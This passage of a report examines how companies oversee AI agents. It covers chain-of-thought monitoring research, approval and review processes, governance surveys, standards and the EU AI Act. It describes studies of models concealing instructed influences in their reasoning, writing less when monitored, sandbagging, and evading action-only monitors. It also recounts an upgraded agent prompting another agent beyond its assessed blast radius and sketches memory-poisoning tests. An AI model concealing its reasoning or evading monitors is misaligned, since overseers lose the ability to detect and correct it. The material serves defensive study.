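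Scores from different studies may not be comparable. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a score that ignores false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get full marks.

Chance can also produce a false trend in monitorability. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, one model had mostly stopped doing so late in training, and random variation made its monitorability appear to fall. The team now uses 60% of the runs to select problems where the intervention has a real effect and calculates the score from the remaining runs.

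### Influences that leave little trace

Leading reasoning models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across OpenAI's tests. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) gives reasons to expect monitoring to work less well in ordinary use. In most tests of monitors, the model is told to hide something or given a reason to, and the instruction tends to appear in its reasoning.

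Seven models received tasks that included an irrelevant detail, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices. In one version, the detail was a passing remark. In the other, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had. The monitor, a version of GPT-5, was told which detail to look for, which a company's monitor would rarely be. The table shows how often the monitor detected the detail's influence when it had changed the model's answer. In the last column, the model also had standing instructions from the developer to focus on relevant factors.

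| Task | Told to act and conceal | Passing remark | Passing remark, with instructions to concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings, such as scoring job candidates | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Choosing a code library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

A developer might reasonably add such instructions to reduce bias, but for everyday choices the instructions barely reduced it and removed most of the evidence of it.

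Detection improved when the model had to connect several scattered facts before the detail could affect its choice, rising from 12% to 51% on a subset of the everyday choices. This suggests that a monitor is more likely to catch a plan with many steps than a slight preference for one supplier. But more capable models can do more without writing anything down. The two strongest Claude models had to write out their reasoning only when chains reached 15 facts, compared with six for the other models.

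### From fragile opportunity to measured decline

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI laboratories argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when AI systems "think" in human language, people can check their written reasoning for an intent to misbehave. They said this opportunity might not last and accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. They asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect monitorability.

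The evidence still looked fairly hopeful in March 2026. OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which suggested that they might also struggle to hide things from a monitor. More training after the initial stage and more time to think both made models worse at controlling their reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, is less reassuring. It examines two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning when asked. Models that predicted text better after pretraining, their initial training, were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards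 a model for good answers, could increase its control over its reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

If better pretraining has this effect, the decline is partly a by-product of ordinary progress, and a developer can't avoid it just by not training models to hide things. draganover (2026) collects more evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and urges all leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models.

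The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reached a similar conclusion by testing models before release. In May 2026, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

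*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. They also go undetected more often than earlier models did when monitors see only their actions.

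These tests show what models can do, not how often they do it in production. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning will not necessarily conceal a bad payment, and the institute has no figures for how often models omit information without being told to. However, Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

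Models may also behave differently when they expect to be watched. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. A company that mentions its monitor in an agent's instructions could therefore give that monitor less reasoning to check.

### What deployers receive

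Researchers inside a laboratory can usually read a model's full reasoning, but many of its customers can't. What a customer receives depends on the provider and the model:

| Model | What the customer can read |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning models, through its API | A summary on request, but not the full reasoning |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, through its API | A summary |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, gpt-oss-120b and Grok 3 Mini | The full reasoning |

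OpenAI can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer can't read. The customer's software can send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. Vercel, which sells access to many providers' models, lists the summary option in a guide that uses GPT-6 Astra as its example.

An API may not return even a summary of a model's reasoning. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained that summaries from an older model were often missing. OpenAI replied that this was expected under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools. It said it had improved summaries for GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for older ones. Because agents depend on tools, a company should test whether it receives summaries for the requests its agent actually sends.

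A summary may also leave out the one sentence that would have explained a payment, and a customer without the original reasoning can't tell. Published scores are only a rough guide for customers who see just the summaries. OpenAI reports monitorability results for its new reasoning models and several older ones, but it can calculate those results from reasoning that customers never see. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's figures for the Claude models are closer to a customer's experience, because their monitor had only the summaries.

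If a monitor finds nothing suspicious, the company should record whether the monitor read the model's full reasoning, a summary of it or nothing at all, because otherwise a missing summary will look the same as one that contained nothing suspicious.

### When the model changes

A company that spends months adjusting a monitor to one model can lose much of the benefit when it upgrades the model. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) show how much training alone can affect monitorability. They trained two small models on different mixtures of data and scored them with the same monitor. One model's average monitorability score (g-mean²) was 0.54 after training on a mixture without instruction-following exercises, and 0.64 after further training on those exercises. Training the same model only on science problems made it less monitorable on programming tasks. Better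 performance did not reliably bring better monitorability, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be easier or harder to monitor.

The loss could easily go unnoticed on a dashboard. In the earlier example of a million tool calls a day, the detector raised nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If a new model wrote less about its plans and detection fell from 90% to 50%, the daily total would drop from about 1,009 alerts to 1,005.

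The company can check whether detection falls by keeping a set of test cases with known harm, such as a planted instruction to renew a contract, and running them on both models before the switch. The tests should use the same standing instructions and form of reasoning as the live system. If detection falls, the company can adjust the monitor, keep the old model longer or reduce what the agent may do.

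### Whether to rely on written reasoning

One side of the debate wants developers to preserve readable reasoning as a security feature. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it, because unmonitorable systems undermine accountability. The dispute became public in September 2026, when safety researchers said that GPT-6 Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards unmonitorable models, and that he was among the researchers who in 2025 asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models' reasoning is.

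Preserving monitorability may be technically possible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. The reward does not involve a monitor, which matters because a model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to hide things from it. Monitorability improved in all three models that the team had deliberately made harder to monitor. Those were research models, so it is unclear whether the method would offset the decline in the largest commercial models.

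The other side wants companies to rely on limits and effects they can verify. Clinton draws this lesson from Anthropic's incident-response agent, whose written reasoning explained an unexpected request only after the agent had made it, and advises companies to limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on assumptions about what the current model can't do. Bengio and colleagues similarly want continuous monitoring to run independently of the agent, without relying on its own reports.

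The second position is stronger for a company deciding what to do now. The company can't retrain a provider's model or insist on seeing its full reasoning, but it can stop an agent from paying without an approved invoice and compare the agent's report of its actions with the payment service's records. These controls work equally well if the next model doesn't write out its reasoning.

Limits on a model's actions can't cover every case, so its reasoning is still worth monitoring. If a payment is within the rules but made for the wrong purpose, the reasoning may be the only warning. The UK institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. A company can reasonably block an action because the reasoning behind it looks suspicious, but it shouldn't approve one because the reasoning looks innocent. Large customers can also ask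 for monitorability results and access to reasoning before they choose a model, which would give providers a commercial reason to preserve both.

### Why the cloud had no close counterpart

Cloud security teams also had to work out intent, but the doubt at Capital One was about the person who sent the commands, not why the software obeyed them.

Upgrades to that software could introduce faults but did not usually make its purpose harder to discover, whereas the improvements that customers pay for in AI models can obscure a model's purpose.

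Written reasoning also fails two of the five tests for a mature control. It comes from the same model the company is trying to monitor, and a customer who receives only a summary can't check that summary against the original reasoning.

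## How organisations decide which AI uses to allow

A company can decide whether to use a provider's model to pay invoices, even though it can't make that model easier to monitor. The other controls depend on decisions like this one. For example, someone has to choose a $5,000 limit before a gateway can enforce it, and someone has to agree to own a system before they can be listed as its owner in an inventory.

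### From request to retirement

Companies organise approval in different ways. The version below applies advice from OpenAI and Anthropic to the invoice agent, with invented details.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The head of accounts payable explains what the agent is for and agrees to answer for it | The business team |
| Risk assessment | Security examines what the agent reads and can do, legal checks whether a payment could commit the company to a contract, and the data team checks which supplier records it needs | Each team, for its own part |
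| Conditions | The agent may pay approved invoices of up to $5,000 and must refer new contracts to a manager | An executive with authority to accept the remaining risk |
| Limited rollout | Two clerks use the agent for a month while security watches its records | The owner and security |
| Wider access | The whole department starts using it | The same executive, after seeing the results |
| Review | The owner and security repeat the assessment on a set date or after an important change | The owner and security, or the executive if the risk has grown |
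| Retirement | Engineers withdraw the agent's credentials and connections but keep its records | The owner |

Good test results are not enough to approve an AI agent. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) separates evaluation, which measures an agent's behaviour in tests, from compliance with laws and policies, and from governance, which includes having an owner, monitoring and a way to hold someone accountable. An agent that processes invoices could handle every test invoice correctly and break no law, yet still be unready because nobody would respond to an alert at night.

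By default, Anthropic enables an agent for a small group, watches its telemetry and then expands access. OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate" before an agent's reach grows, where the team has to write down how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. OpenAI also wants responders to rehearse scenarios such as a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before an agent gets broad autonomy.

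Sure (2026) suggests in *AGL-1* how departments could divide the continuing work. Risk, legal and compliance staff would set policy with the engineers who run the AI platform. Those engineers, security staff and the owners of the business applications would jointly control agents' actions. Data and privacy teams would help govern what agents remember. Sure is an independent researcher and offers no evidence that this arrangement works better than others.

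Organisations spread AI governance work across many departments. Treasury & Risk (2025) reports a survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in which privacy staff had AI governance duties at 57% of organisations and legal and compliance staff at 55%. Captain Compliance's *Unveiling the Future of AI Governance* adds security at 53%, IT at 52% and data governance at 44%. The privacy figure may be high because the IAPP tends to reach people who work in privacy.

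The final decision often involves fewer people. In Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), 42% of organisations gave decisions about buying and adopting AI to the chief information officer or head of IT. In most of these organisations, the same executive also answers for any resulting harm, and so has a reason to judge their own choice low-risk. Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assessments, recommends keeping one accountable executive but requiring security, legal and business teams to contribute to the decision. A company could also prevent anyone who requests an agent from accepting its risk.

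### Anthropic's four questions

Clinton describes four questions that Anthropic's security team asks about each proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in? This means anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email, web pages or public code. If the answer is "nothing", Clinton considers the risk specific to agents to be near zero.
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf? Reading is less risky than writing, and the ability to call tools, run code or contact outside networks adds to the risk. The team also needs to know whose identity the agent uses.
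3. What is the blast radius if the agent is misaligned? The team multiplies scope by severity as a rough guide. Scope might range from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an oddity to a serious incident.
4. What observability does the company have? Staff need to be able to distinguish the agent's actions from a user's, and the records should reach the company's SIEM.

The team then applies *least agency*, granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. Clinton advises using the questions to find the conditions under which the company would approve an agent, rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

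For Anthropic's incident-response agent, the answers were reassuring:

| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None. The agent read only internal logs and Slack messages, so planting an instruction would require an insider or a compromised account |
| Actions and identity | It used its own service account. It could read logs, post on Slack and create documents, but not edit, delete, change permissions or contact outside services |
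| Blast radius | At worst, some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a restricted Slack channel |
| Observability | Every action reached the SIEM, so staff expected to notice anything unusual within minutes |

Other companies should check whether the first answer holds for them, because their logs can contain text supplied by outsiders, such as the web address a visitor requested or a name typed into a form. An attacker could put an instruction there without access to any internal system.

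After the upgrade from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the agent asked another agent on Slack to write a fix. The list of the agent's permissions was still correct, but the assessment of its blast radius was wrong. The team had assumed that, at worst, a message would reveal log lines to people in the channel, and had not considered that a message could prompt another agent to act. Clinton describes the new worst case as a submitted code change containing a production log line. Anthropic considered this acceptable, and agents now regularly make such requests to each other during its incident response.

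The answer on observability also looks optimistic. Staff learned from logs afterwards how the agent had reached its decision, and Clinton mentions no alert. The agent was allowed to post on Slack, so a check for forbidden actions would not have flagged the post. A more cautious assessment would cover who or what can read an agent's messages and what those readers can do.

### Reach, remaining harm and the next decision

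OpenAI's method separates three things that the phrase "blast radius" can blur together. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Measure | Meaning | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach | The invoice mailbox, suppliers' bank details and the payment service |
| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible after the company enforces its controls | Paying a disputed invoice or disclosing bank details |
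| Maximum completed effect | The most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision | Paying every approved invoice of up to $5,000 |

Suppose 60 approved invoices are waiting, with an average value of $2,000, and none exceeds the agent's $5,000 limit. The agent could pay out all $120,000 before anyone made another decision, even if the company had meant to hold some payments back during a dispute. Requiring a manager to approve anything beyond $20,000 a day would limit the agent to paying out that amount alone each day.

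A daily limit would not protect the bank details. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before the agent sends a reply doesn't remove its access to sensitive records or stop it from disclosing them through another permitted route. The company using the agent therefore has to limit what it can read as well as what it can send.

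These measures also help explain why the incident-response agent's new behaviour did little harm. The most the agent could do by itself went from posting a message to submitting a code change, but the code still could not reach production without a person's independent approval.

Anthropic's questions focus more on whether staff would notice a problem. OpenAI's measures show more clearly how much a company relies on its controls, because they let the assessor compare what an agent can reach with the harm it could still do with the controls in place. Both methods depend on how well the assessor can imagine what could go wrong, and neither company reports whether its method has reduced incidents.

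### When to reopen an approval

OpenAI's checklist calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment that could change its impact. It does not list a new model, so a company that followed the list literally could have made Anthropic's upgrade without any review.

Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) points out that replacing a model can change an application's quality, cost, region and contractual exposure without changing its business purpose. An approval based only on purpose would miss this. A fuller set of triggers might look like this:

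| Change | What could go wrong | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | The agent finds new uses for its existing permissions | Repeat safety tests, reconsider the worst case and start again with a small group |
| New tool or action | The agent can cause a new kind of harm | Block the new action until its owner and security have reviewed it |
| New data source | The agent reads planted instructions or sensitive records | Reassess untrusted content and possible disclosure |
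| More autonomy | The agent can do more before anyone intervenes | Return the decision to the executive who accepted the risk |
| New execution environment | The agent can reach different files, credentials or networks | Repeat the security review |
| Connection to another agent | One agent obtains the effects of the other's permissions | Assess the two together |

Fully reviewing every model update would often be impractical, because a company may use hundreds of agents and providers release new versions frequently. The lighter response in the first row is a reasonable minimum, but it works only if the approval names the exact model version and the company finds out when the provider changes it.

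Clinton advises companies to plan for what models will be able to do in six months. A company that does this assumes that a later model may use any of its permissions in ways the current one does not. An assessment made this way should stay valid longer, though the company may grant fewer permissions at first.

A risk register, the list of risks a company has identified and how it has decided to handle them, can also become outdated. Clinton argues that a register reviewed every quarter can't govern systems that change faster than staff can document them, and suggests that an agent could help keep it up to date. People with the authority to accept a risk would still decide whether to do so. Clinton says revised risk scores will reach them if the company has a live register backed by an executive risk council.

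### What surveys show

Roughly a third of organisations appear to have a finished AI policy. ISACA, a professional association that sells AI training and credentials, reported in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) that 38% had a formal, comprehensive policy, up from 28% in 2025. Another 30% had a limited policy and 25% had none. According to ComplexDiscovery, IBM's study of breached organisations found that 32% had a policy in place, down from 37%. The two surveys show opposite trends, but they cover different groups, and IBM's sample changes each year.

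Fewer organisations enforce their rules or coordinate the people responsible for them. In IBM's study, the share of organisations with strict approval processes for AI fell from 45% to 38%, and only 19% reported that their governance and security teams worked together. In an earlier release from the same ISACA poll, ISACA (2026), 18% of respondents said their organisation enforced a rule requiring staff to disclose substantial use of AI in their work. Another 20% said their organisation had such a rule but did not enforce it consistently.

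The ISACA poll also found confusion about who would ultimately be responsible for serious harm from an AI system. Of the respondents, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% didn't know. When asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know. Some of those organisations may have a good procedure for this, but it is of limited use if the staff who need it don't know about it.

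AI agents often remain deployed after they are no longer needed. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and found that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38% said they required human approval for the action and 11% that they blocked it automatically. Token Security, which sells agent security software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

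*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which only 14.4% of technical teams said that agents went live with full security and IT approval. The paper concludes that most other agents lack adequate review, monitoring and accountable owners. The survey figure does not support this conclusion, because an agent without full approval may still have had a partial review, and its approval status does not show whether anyone monitors it.

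### Whether governance prevents incidents

The evidence that governance reduces incidents is weak. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations and scored their practices on a four-level scale. Those with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function. The comparison is partly circular because governance is part of the score. The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, while the share of organisations reporting AI incidents stayed at about 8%.

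In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent in the past year. The surveys covered different people and different kinds of incident, and a security specialist may count events that executives answering a consultancy's survey never hear about. Until surveys use a common definition of an incident, they can't reliably show whether governance makes incidents less frequent.

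An organisation might require access controls before approving an AI use, and IBM's figures suggest that these controls may be associated with fewer AI-related breaches. In IBM's sample of breached organisations, 21% had an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls on their AI. Across the whole sample, 60% did not report using such controls. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 32% of the organisations without access controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 4% of those with them.

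The real difference may be much smaller. The questions are worded differently, and people whose AI has just been breached are more likely to conclude that its controls were not "proper". Organisations with access controls may also have had better security in general. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that incident rates were similar for open-source models and models from outside vendors, which suggests that approving a supplier removes only a small part of the risk.

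Some studies measure business value instead. In a Gartner (2025) survey of 360 people, organisations that regularly assessed their AI systems were over three times more likely to report high value from generative AI. This result does not show whether assessments reduce incidents, and successful companies may simply have more money for assessments.

### Policies on paper and slow approvals

Critics say that much AI governance never reaches the systems it is supposed to govern. Wilson (2026) writes in *A live operational risk*, "AI governance exists on paper. Enforcement doesn't". Frontier, a research firm that advises technology executives, describes the problem as the distance between a business rule and the place where it must take effect. An approved model can still make an unauthorised decision, and logging an agent's actions won't stop it from spending the budget before anyone reads the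 log.

An organisation can attach a control to each condition of approval. A gateway rule can enforce "pay only approved invoices", and a setting in the identity system can enforce "use by two clerks only". Software rules can't enforce some conditions, such as "use good judgement with suppliers", so a named person has to check them. If neither a control nor a person can enforce a condition, the organisation should not count it as reducing the risk.

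The opposite complaint is that approval is so slow that staff avoid it. In Merge's *The 2026 state of enterprise AI governance* (2026), 28% of about 1,500 US employees said they skipped asking for permission because IT was too slow. Merge is a software vendor with an interest in the problem, and the survey excluded IT and security staff, who might have explained some of the delays. But Clinton, arguing from the security side, also says that refusing a request can lead to unapproved use that produces no telemetry and usually has no off switch.

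Gartner (2026) recommends basing controls on an agent's level of autonomy instead of applying the same governance to every agent. In Digital Terminal's *Gartner Predicts 40% of Enterprises Will Decommission Autonomous AI Agents by 2027*, Gartner's Shiva Varma warns that heavy restrictions on simple agents encourage unapproved development, while light restrictions on autonomous ones increase risk. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discovered only after incidents.

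Under such a system, an agent that only drafts replies from public documents might get approval the same day, while one that moves money would need a full assessment. Many organisations already do something similar for individual actions. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and required human review for riskier ones.

A company may put an agent in the wrong risk category. Anthropic's incident-response agent seemed low-risk until a new model used Slack for another purpose. Staff who want a quick answer may also describe a request as simpler than it is. A fast approval route is safer if the platform enforces the limits of each approval, so that an agent approved only to draft replies cannot send them.

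People whose requests are refused are less likely to look for a way around the process if they know what to change. OpenAI advises companies to tell operators which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

### Central cloud teams and preset limits

Cloud computing created a similar conflict between speed and control. Engineers could create a server in minutes, but requiring a committee to approve each one would have removed much of the benefit. Many companies set up a central cloud team that chose limits once and built them into the accounts it gave engineers. The team might block public storage, keep the activity log on and restrict where engineers could create servers. Engineers could then work within those limits without asking permission each time.

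A preset limit does better than a committee on two of the five tests for a mature control, because it applies to every request in the account and produces the same result each time. The company still needs to assess how it intends to use the account, and the OCC found this kind of assessment lacking at Capital One.

Some companies manage AI centrally. Anthropic's compliance staff, who are not engineers, built their own agents on an internal platform where the company could see them. In a Gartner survey (2025), almost 60% of leaders at organisations with high AI maturity said they had centralised their AI strategy, governance, data and infrastructure. A central platform can give every agent an identity, a gateway and a log before its builder writes any instructions.

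These limits apply only to agents on the platform, whereas a cloud provider can enforce an account's limits on every request made through that account. A central AI team also can't decide as much in advance as a cloud provider can. AWS can detect that a storage bucket is public without knowing anything about the customer's business. A central AI team can require every payment to match an approved invoice, but someone who understands accounts payable still has to decide whether an agent should make payments at all.

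## Responsibilities set by contracts, standards and law

A central AI team can enforce limits only on the parts of an agent that its company controls. If the invoice agent runs on a provider's platform, the provider operates much of the software that would enforce those limits. The company then depends on its contract with the provider, outside standards and sometimes the law.

### Who secures which part

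Microsoft applies the cloud's shared responsibility model to AI, dividing responsibilities according to what the customer buys. A Microsoft guide divides an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. A company that rents only servers and brings its own model has to secure the model, the data and the application. If it builds on Azure AI, Microsoft takes responsibility for the platform. If it buys a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft also takes responsibility for the application. In all three cases the customer remains responsible for its own data and for how its staff use the system.

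This division works well for software that answers questions. An agent bought as a finished product can also act in the customer's systems with the customer's authority, so OpenAI also asks who manages the agent and where its harness runs. The table applies OpenAI's guide to the invoice agent.

| Part | Agent the company runs itself | Agent on the provider's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider secures it, unless the company hosts its own | The provider |
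| Harness | The company | The provider |
| Credentials | The company issues, stores and revokes them | The provider protects those it holds; the company decides what they can reach |
| Tools | The company | The company chooses and limits them; the provider enforces the limits on its platform |
| Logs | The company, except for the provider's records of the model | The provider produces most of them; the company has to find out which it can get |
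| Approvals | The company sets the rules and enforces them | The company decides when a person must approve; the platform has to wait for the answer |

Many agents have features of both columns. For example, a harness on the provider's servers might reach the payment service through a gateway in the company's own network. OpenAI points out that the company remains responsible for the gateway even though a remote agent sends the request.

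Suppose that the invoice agent renews the document-signing subscription. If the company never required approval for new contracts, the company is at fault in either column. If it did require approval but the provider's platform ignored the setting, the provider is at fault. OpenAI says that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. This position is convenient for providers, but it is sensible for customers to plan around it, since suppliers will usually look first to the company whose agent made the payment. It is better to settle the division of blame in a contract than to argue about it after an incident, as AWS and two senators did after the Capital One theft.

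### Duties that neither side can fully meet

A contract can require the provider to hand over its records, but it cannot give the company a reliable explanation of why the model renewed. Nobody has that explanation, because even the model's full written reasoning may not match what produced the payment.

Prompt injection raises a similar difficulty, since neither the provider nor the company can promise that every attack will fail. Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them can ensure an agent's safety alone. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) in May to identify who is accountable for what among such parties.

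A contract can still cover the practical matters that companies discover too late:

- how much notice the provider gives before it changes the model
- which records of tool calls the customer can export, and how long the provider keeps its own
- how quickly the provider reports an incident
- what evidence it will supply afterwards

OpenAI accepts that customers may be unable to see parts of a provider's infrastructure and advises them to find out what evidence they can get. Small customers can rarely negotiate contract terms about such evidence, so they have to rely more on published standards.

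### What the standards require

Companies often cite the main AI standards together, although these standards serve different purposes. A management standard describes how an organisation should make and review decisions, a control list names particular safeguards, and a risk list describes what can go wrong.

ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation to keep an inventory of its AI systems, assess their risks, put controls in place and evaluate the results. Bandara and colleagues compare it with ISO 27001, the long-established information security standard. For the invoice agent, an auditor would expect an inventory entry, a risk assessment, a named owner and evidence that somebody reviewed the agent on schedule. The standard doesn't prescribe a payment limit. A company could hold a certificate and still let the agent sign contracts, provided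 it had assessed and accepted that risk.

A certification applies only within its stated scope. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot among the products that the company's ISO 42001 certification covers. This gives a customer who builds an agent on Foundry some assurance about how Microsoft manages Foundry, but the certification does not cover the customer's agent.

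NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is voluntary and covers similar topics under four headings. "Govern" means assigning responsibility, "map" means describing a system's setting and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing it, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the risks. A company can use the framework to structure its assessment of the invoice agent, but NIST does not certify that anyone follows it.

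NIST's newer work is closer to a list of controls. In August 2025 it proposed *overlays* for securing AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. An overlay selects safeguards from NIST's existing catalogue of security controls and adapts them to one kind of system, so a security team that already uses the catalogue would not have to learn a new one. NIST also has an initiative on standards for agents and is working on agent identity. OpenAI says that many of the frameworks it relies on are still being extended to cover agents.

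The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, first released in July 2025, is the most detailed of these documents, with 243 control objectives in 18 areas. It also assigns controls to roles such as cloud provider, model provider and application provider, so it is useful for dividing responsibilities. Before signing a contract, a company could use the matching questionnaire to ask a provider which controls it operates. Providers can publish their answers in the Alliance's registry, but a self-assessment is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

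OWASP, a non-profit group best known for its list of common flaws in websites, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* in December 2025. Several of its ten risks match cases already described, including attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of permitted tools, abuse of identity and privilege, and compromised components from suppliers. The list also covers unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread between agents, people trusting an agent too much, and agents that depart from their intended behaviour. A security team can turn each risk into a test. For poisoned memory, the team might plant a false bank account in the invoice agent's stored notes and check whether a payment goes there the next day.

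| Document | Kind | Use for the invoice agent | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management standard | Show that the company assesses and reviews its agents | Yes, for the organisation's management system |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Management framework | Structure the risk assessment | No |
| NIST control overlays | Control list | Choose safeguards from a familiar catalogue | No separate scheme |
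| AI Controls Matrix | Control list | Find out which controls the provider operates | Through the Alliance's registry, at different levels of assurance |
| OWASP's agentic list | Risk list | Plan security tests | No |

SOC 2, an auditor's report on a supplier's controls, is not in the table because it has no criteria specific to AI. Bandara and colleagues describe it as the dominant trust standard in North American software purchasing. An auditor can apply its general security and confidentiality criteria to an AI product, but how far those criteria cover the product depends on the auditor's interpretation.

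### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and those duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start. The European Union blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

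| High-risk group | Examples | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, credit assessment, biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by safety laws listed in Annex I | Some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Union, systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. For agents, the exemption will often depend on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. Anthropic's incident-response agent began using its permissions in a new way after only its model was changed, which is a good argument for sometimes treating a new model as a significant change.

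The invoice agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because paying suppliers is not among the listed uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall inside them. Five articles set the main duties for such an agent:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it |
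| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release |

**Logging.** According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must record events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies fields, such as when each use began and ended and who checked the result, only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a recruitment agent has to work out for itself which events are relevant.

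Logs must be kept for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* confirms for providers. The period must suit the system's purpose, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Logs kept for six months would still have existed when the Capital One theft was discovered, but those from the Claude break-in of January 2026 would have been gone by the time Anthropic found it in August.

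Both retention duties apply only to the logs that each party controls. If a recruitment agent runs on a provider's platform, the deployer may hold very few of the logs. It could meet its own duty and still be unable to reconstruct a decision, unless the contract lets it export the rest.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article requires only that people can interpret outputs with the methods available, so a provider can comply without fully explaining why a model acted as it did.

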